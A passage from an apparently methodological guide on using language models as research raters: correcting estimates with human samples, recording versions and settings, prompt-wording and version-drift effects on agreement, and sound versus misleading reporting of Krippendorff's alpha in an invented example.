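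Researchers can also use a random sample with human labels to correct the study's results. The guide lists several methods, including prediction-powered inference, which in its simplest form subtracts the model's average error on the sample from its estimate for the whole collection. Suppose a model labels 30% of 10,000 articles as opinion. On a random 200 of them, the model labels 32% as opinion and humans label 26%. The model overstates the share by 6 points on the sample, so the corrected estimate for the whole collection is 24%.

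### What to fix and record about the model

| Detail | Decide before rating | Keep with the results |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | An exact version, not a general name that the provider can redirect | Provider and full version name |
| Date | A short period for all the ratings | Date and time of each request |
| Prompt | The final wording, with the codebook and any examples | The full text, and how many other prompts the researcher tried |
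| Sampling settings | Temperature (which controls randomness), length limit, and seed if there is one | The same values |
| Number of runs | How many, and how to combine them | The labels from every run |
| Refusals and unusable answers | How many retries, which repairs are allowed, and when a rating counts as missing | The raw answers, and a count of each kind of gap |

A short pilot can show how many runs are needed. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that alpha across repeated runs was between 0.11 and 0.16 for Mistral-22B, so a single run of that model would be close to useless. Most other models exceeded 0.78.

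Researchers should also set the rule for unusable answers before they have results. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score student essays and set such a rule in advance. If a model gave a score that the scale didn't allow, Sunkavalli changed it to the nearest allowed value and kept the original in the data.

### How far prompt wording moves agreement

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five models an original prompt and four paraphrases for each of several scoring tasks. People had checked that the paraphrases kept the same meaning. With temperature close to zero, Fleiss' kappa was 0.89 across five runs of an identical prompt. Across the five wordings, it averaged 0.40 according to the table of results, but 0.24 according to the text. Agreement across wordings was highest when the models judged whether an answer was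 supported by evidence (0.69) and was poor when they rated open-ended answers (0.28).

Subasic and colleagues argue that models are far more sensitive to wording than people are, citing a kappa of 0.80 among ten people who worked from the same paraphrases. The comparison is weaker than it looks because they rescaled the human figures to run from 0 to 1, which may have raised them, and the people's alpha was only 0.63. Randomness in a model's output can also lower agreement as much as rewording the prompt does. At a temperature of 0.7, the kappa for identical prompts fell to 0.39.

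A new wording can move some labels towards people's and others away, leaving average agreement almost unchanged. These results may therefore be compatible with those of Nakamura and colleagues, who found that no single component of a prompt raised average agreement with people by more than about 3 percentage points. In their more reliable studies, two prompts chosen at random from the 64 would lead GPT-OSS-20B to give different labels on about 4% of the texts on which people agreed and 17% of those on which people split.

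A researcher who tries many prompts and reports only the best one will overstate agreement. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) compares this to p-hacking, which means repeating an analysis until it gives the desired result. It is better to choose one prompt, write three or four paraphrases of it, and report the range of human–model alpha across them.

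### How far a new version moves agreement

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) changed the model while keeping the prompts fixed. The models graded how relevant a passage was to a search query on a scale from 0 to 3. One prompt asked for the grade directly, and the other derived it from how well the passage answered a list of questions. The table gives the share of grades that exactly matched the human grade in the 2019 test collection.

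| Change of version | Direct prompt | Question-based prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 55.8% to 35.6% | 39.0% to 45.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | 46.8% to 54.1% | 52.1% to 52.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B | 58.1% to 42.8% | 47.9% to 15.2% |

Variation between repeated runs can't explain changes of this size. When Yu and colleagues ran each Gemini Flash model three times, the share of exact matches varied by less than 0.1 percentage points.

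GPT mini's agreement with the human grades fell by 20 points, but the correlation between its grades and theirs fell only from 0.61 to 0.56. The newer model still ranked passages much as the older one did, but had probably shifted the boundaries between grades. Yu and colleagues list overly strict readings of the criteria among the causes of lost matches. If someone notices the change, a revised prompt might recover much of the agreement.

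It can be difficult to tell that a model has changed when its name stays the same. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes 29 days of questions to Claude Sonnet 5 through its chat interface. On six days in September, the responses gave a later knowledge cutoff, included longer comments and scored hypothetical reforms lower on average (3.41 instead of 3.67). Scores for presidential actions hardly changed. A different model or configuration had probably been running under the same name, and the researchers could tell only because they asked about the knowledge cutoff every day.

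The usual safeguard is to have the model rerate a fixed set of items at intervals, as *OLAF* (2025), a framework for labelling in software engineering, recommends. Sunkavalli tested how large the set must be. All five version changes shifted the average essay score, by up to 133 points out of 1,000, and four changed agreement with human scores. Rescoring 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts, but the smallest needed about 100. If the check finds a change, the researcher should rerun all the items on one version, because mixing versions would confuse differences between items with differences between versions.

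Researchers can rerun a model only if the old version is still available. One of Sunkavalli's 12 models became inaccessible partway through the study. A model that researchers can download and run on their own computers avoids this problem, but it requires hardware and some technical work.

### What published studies disclose

*Who Annotates in NLP?* covers 2,667 rating tasks in 1,603 papers published at leading language-technology venues between 2018 and 2025. Most papers described the raters in broad terms, but far fewer gave the details needed to interpret an agreement figure.

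| Detail | Share of tasks that reported it |
|---|---|
| How the project recruited its raters | 90% |
| Raters' expertise | 87% |
| Number of items | 86% |
| Codebook available | 34% |
| Raters' language proficiency | 24% |
| Training | 19% |

Papers named no agreement statistic for 502 of 766 tasks (66%) from 2018 to 2021 and for 1,103 of 1,901 (58%) from 2022 to 2025. Some of these tasks had only one rater, so there was no agreement to report. Use of Krippendorff's alpha rose from 9% of tasks to 15%. Papers stated how many people rated each item for 69% of tasks in the earlier period and 63% in the later one. Readers need that number to interpret an alpha from a panel of humans and models.

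Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted these details from the papers, so the study itself had to check a model against people. On a sample rated by hand, human–human alpha was 0.585, and the model's alpha with the settled human labels was 0.606. *Who Annotates in NLP?* fairly describes the model as comparable to people, but the model's small lead is not meaningful, because both figures are averages over 25 categories and the lead depends on one category. That category, whether a paper gave the raters' country of origin, had so few positive cases that human–human alpha was −0.05, compared with 0.65 for the model. Without it, the averages would be 0.61 for people and 0.60 for the model.

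The study calls for similar reporting standards for models, including the exact version, prompts, sampling settings and validation. Researchers also need to interpret the agreement values they report. Klie and colleagues found that researchers introducing datasets often gave an agreement value without discussing what it meant, and often calculated it from too few items.

### A sample report

In an invented study, three people and a model each label 300 reader comments, drawn at random from a newspaper's website, as hostile or not. The people work separately and never see the model's labels. Rater C runs out of time with 10 comments left in a shuffled list, and the model refuses to label 40. The middle column reports the results soundly, and the right-hand column reports them misleadingly.

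| | Sound report | Misleading report |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 260 that the model and at least two people labelled | 300 |
| Human-only alpha | 0.84 (0.77 to 0.89) | 0.76 |
| Human–model alpha, average of three pairs | 0.72 (0.64 to 0.79) | Not given |
| Mixed-panel alpha | 0.78 (0.72 to 0.83) | 0.78 |
| Human–model minus human-only | −0.12 (−0.20 to −0.04) | Not given |
| Share labelled hostile | A 30%, B 29%, C 29%, model 38% | Not given |
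| Missing ratings, out of 300 | A 0, B 0, C 10, model 40 (all refusals after one retry) | Not given |
| Human-only alpha on the 40 refused comments | 0.34 | Not given |
| Model | Exact version, 3 November 2026, temperature 0, one run, full prompt in the appendix | "A leading language model" |
| Interpretation | On the comments it answered, the model agreed with people less than they agreed with one another, mostly because it called more comments hostile. | Adding the model improved agreement, so it can replace a human rater. |

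The brackets contain 95% intervals from a bootstrap over comments. Nominal distance applies throughout.

The numbers in the misleading report are correct, but its two alphas cover different sets of comments. The human-only alpha of 0.76 covers all 300 comments, including the 40 that the model refused, and people disagreed on half of those 40. The mixed-panel alpha of 0.78 covers only the 260 comments that the model answered, and people disagreed on 10% of those. Agreement appears to rise because the second alpha excludes the hard comments. On the same 260 comments, adding the model lowers alpha from 0.84 to 0.78.

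The base rates in the sound report suggest the likely cause. Counting each person separately, the model and people disagreed 97 times on those comments, and in 81 of those cases the model chose "hostile" and the person did not. A researcher could read those comments, clarify the boundary in the codebook and retest the model on new ones. The refused comments would still need human raters.
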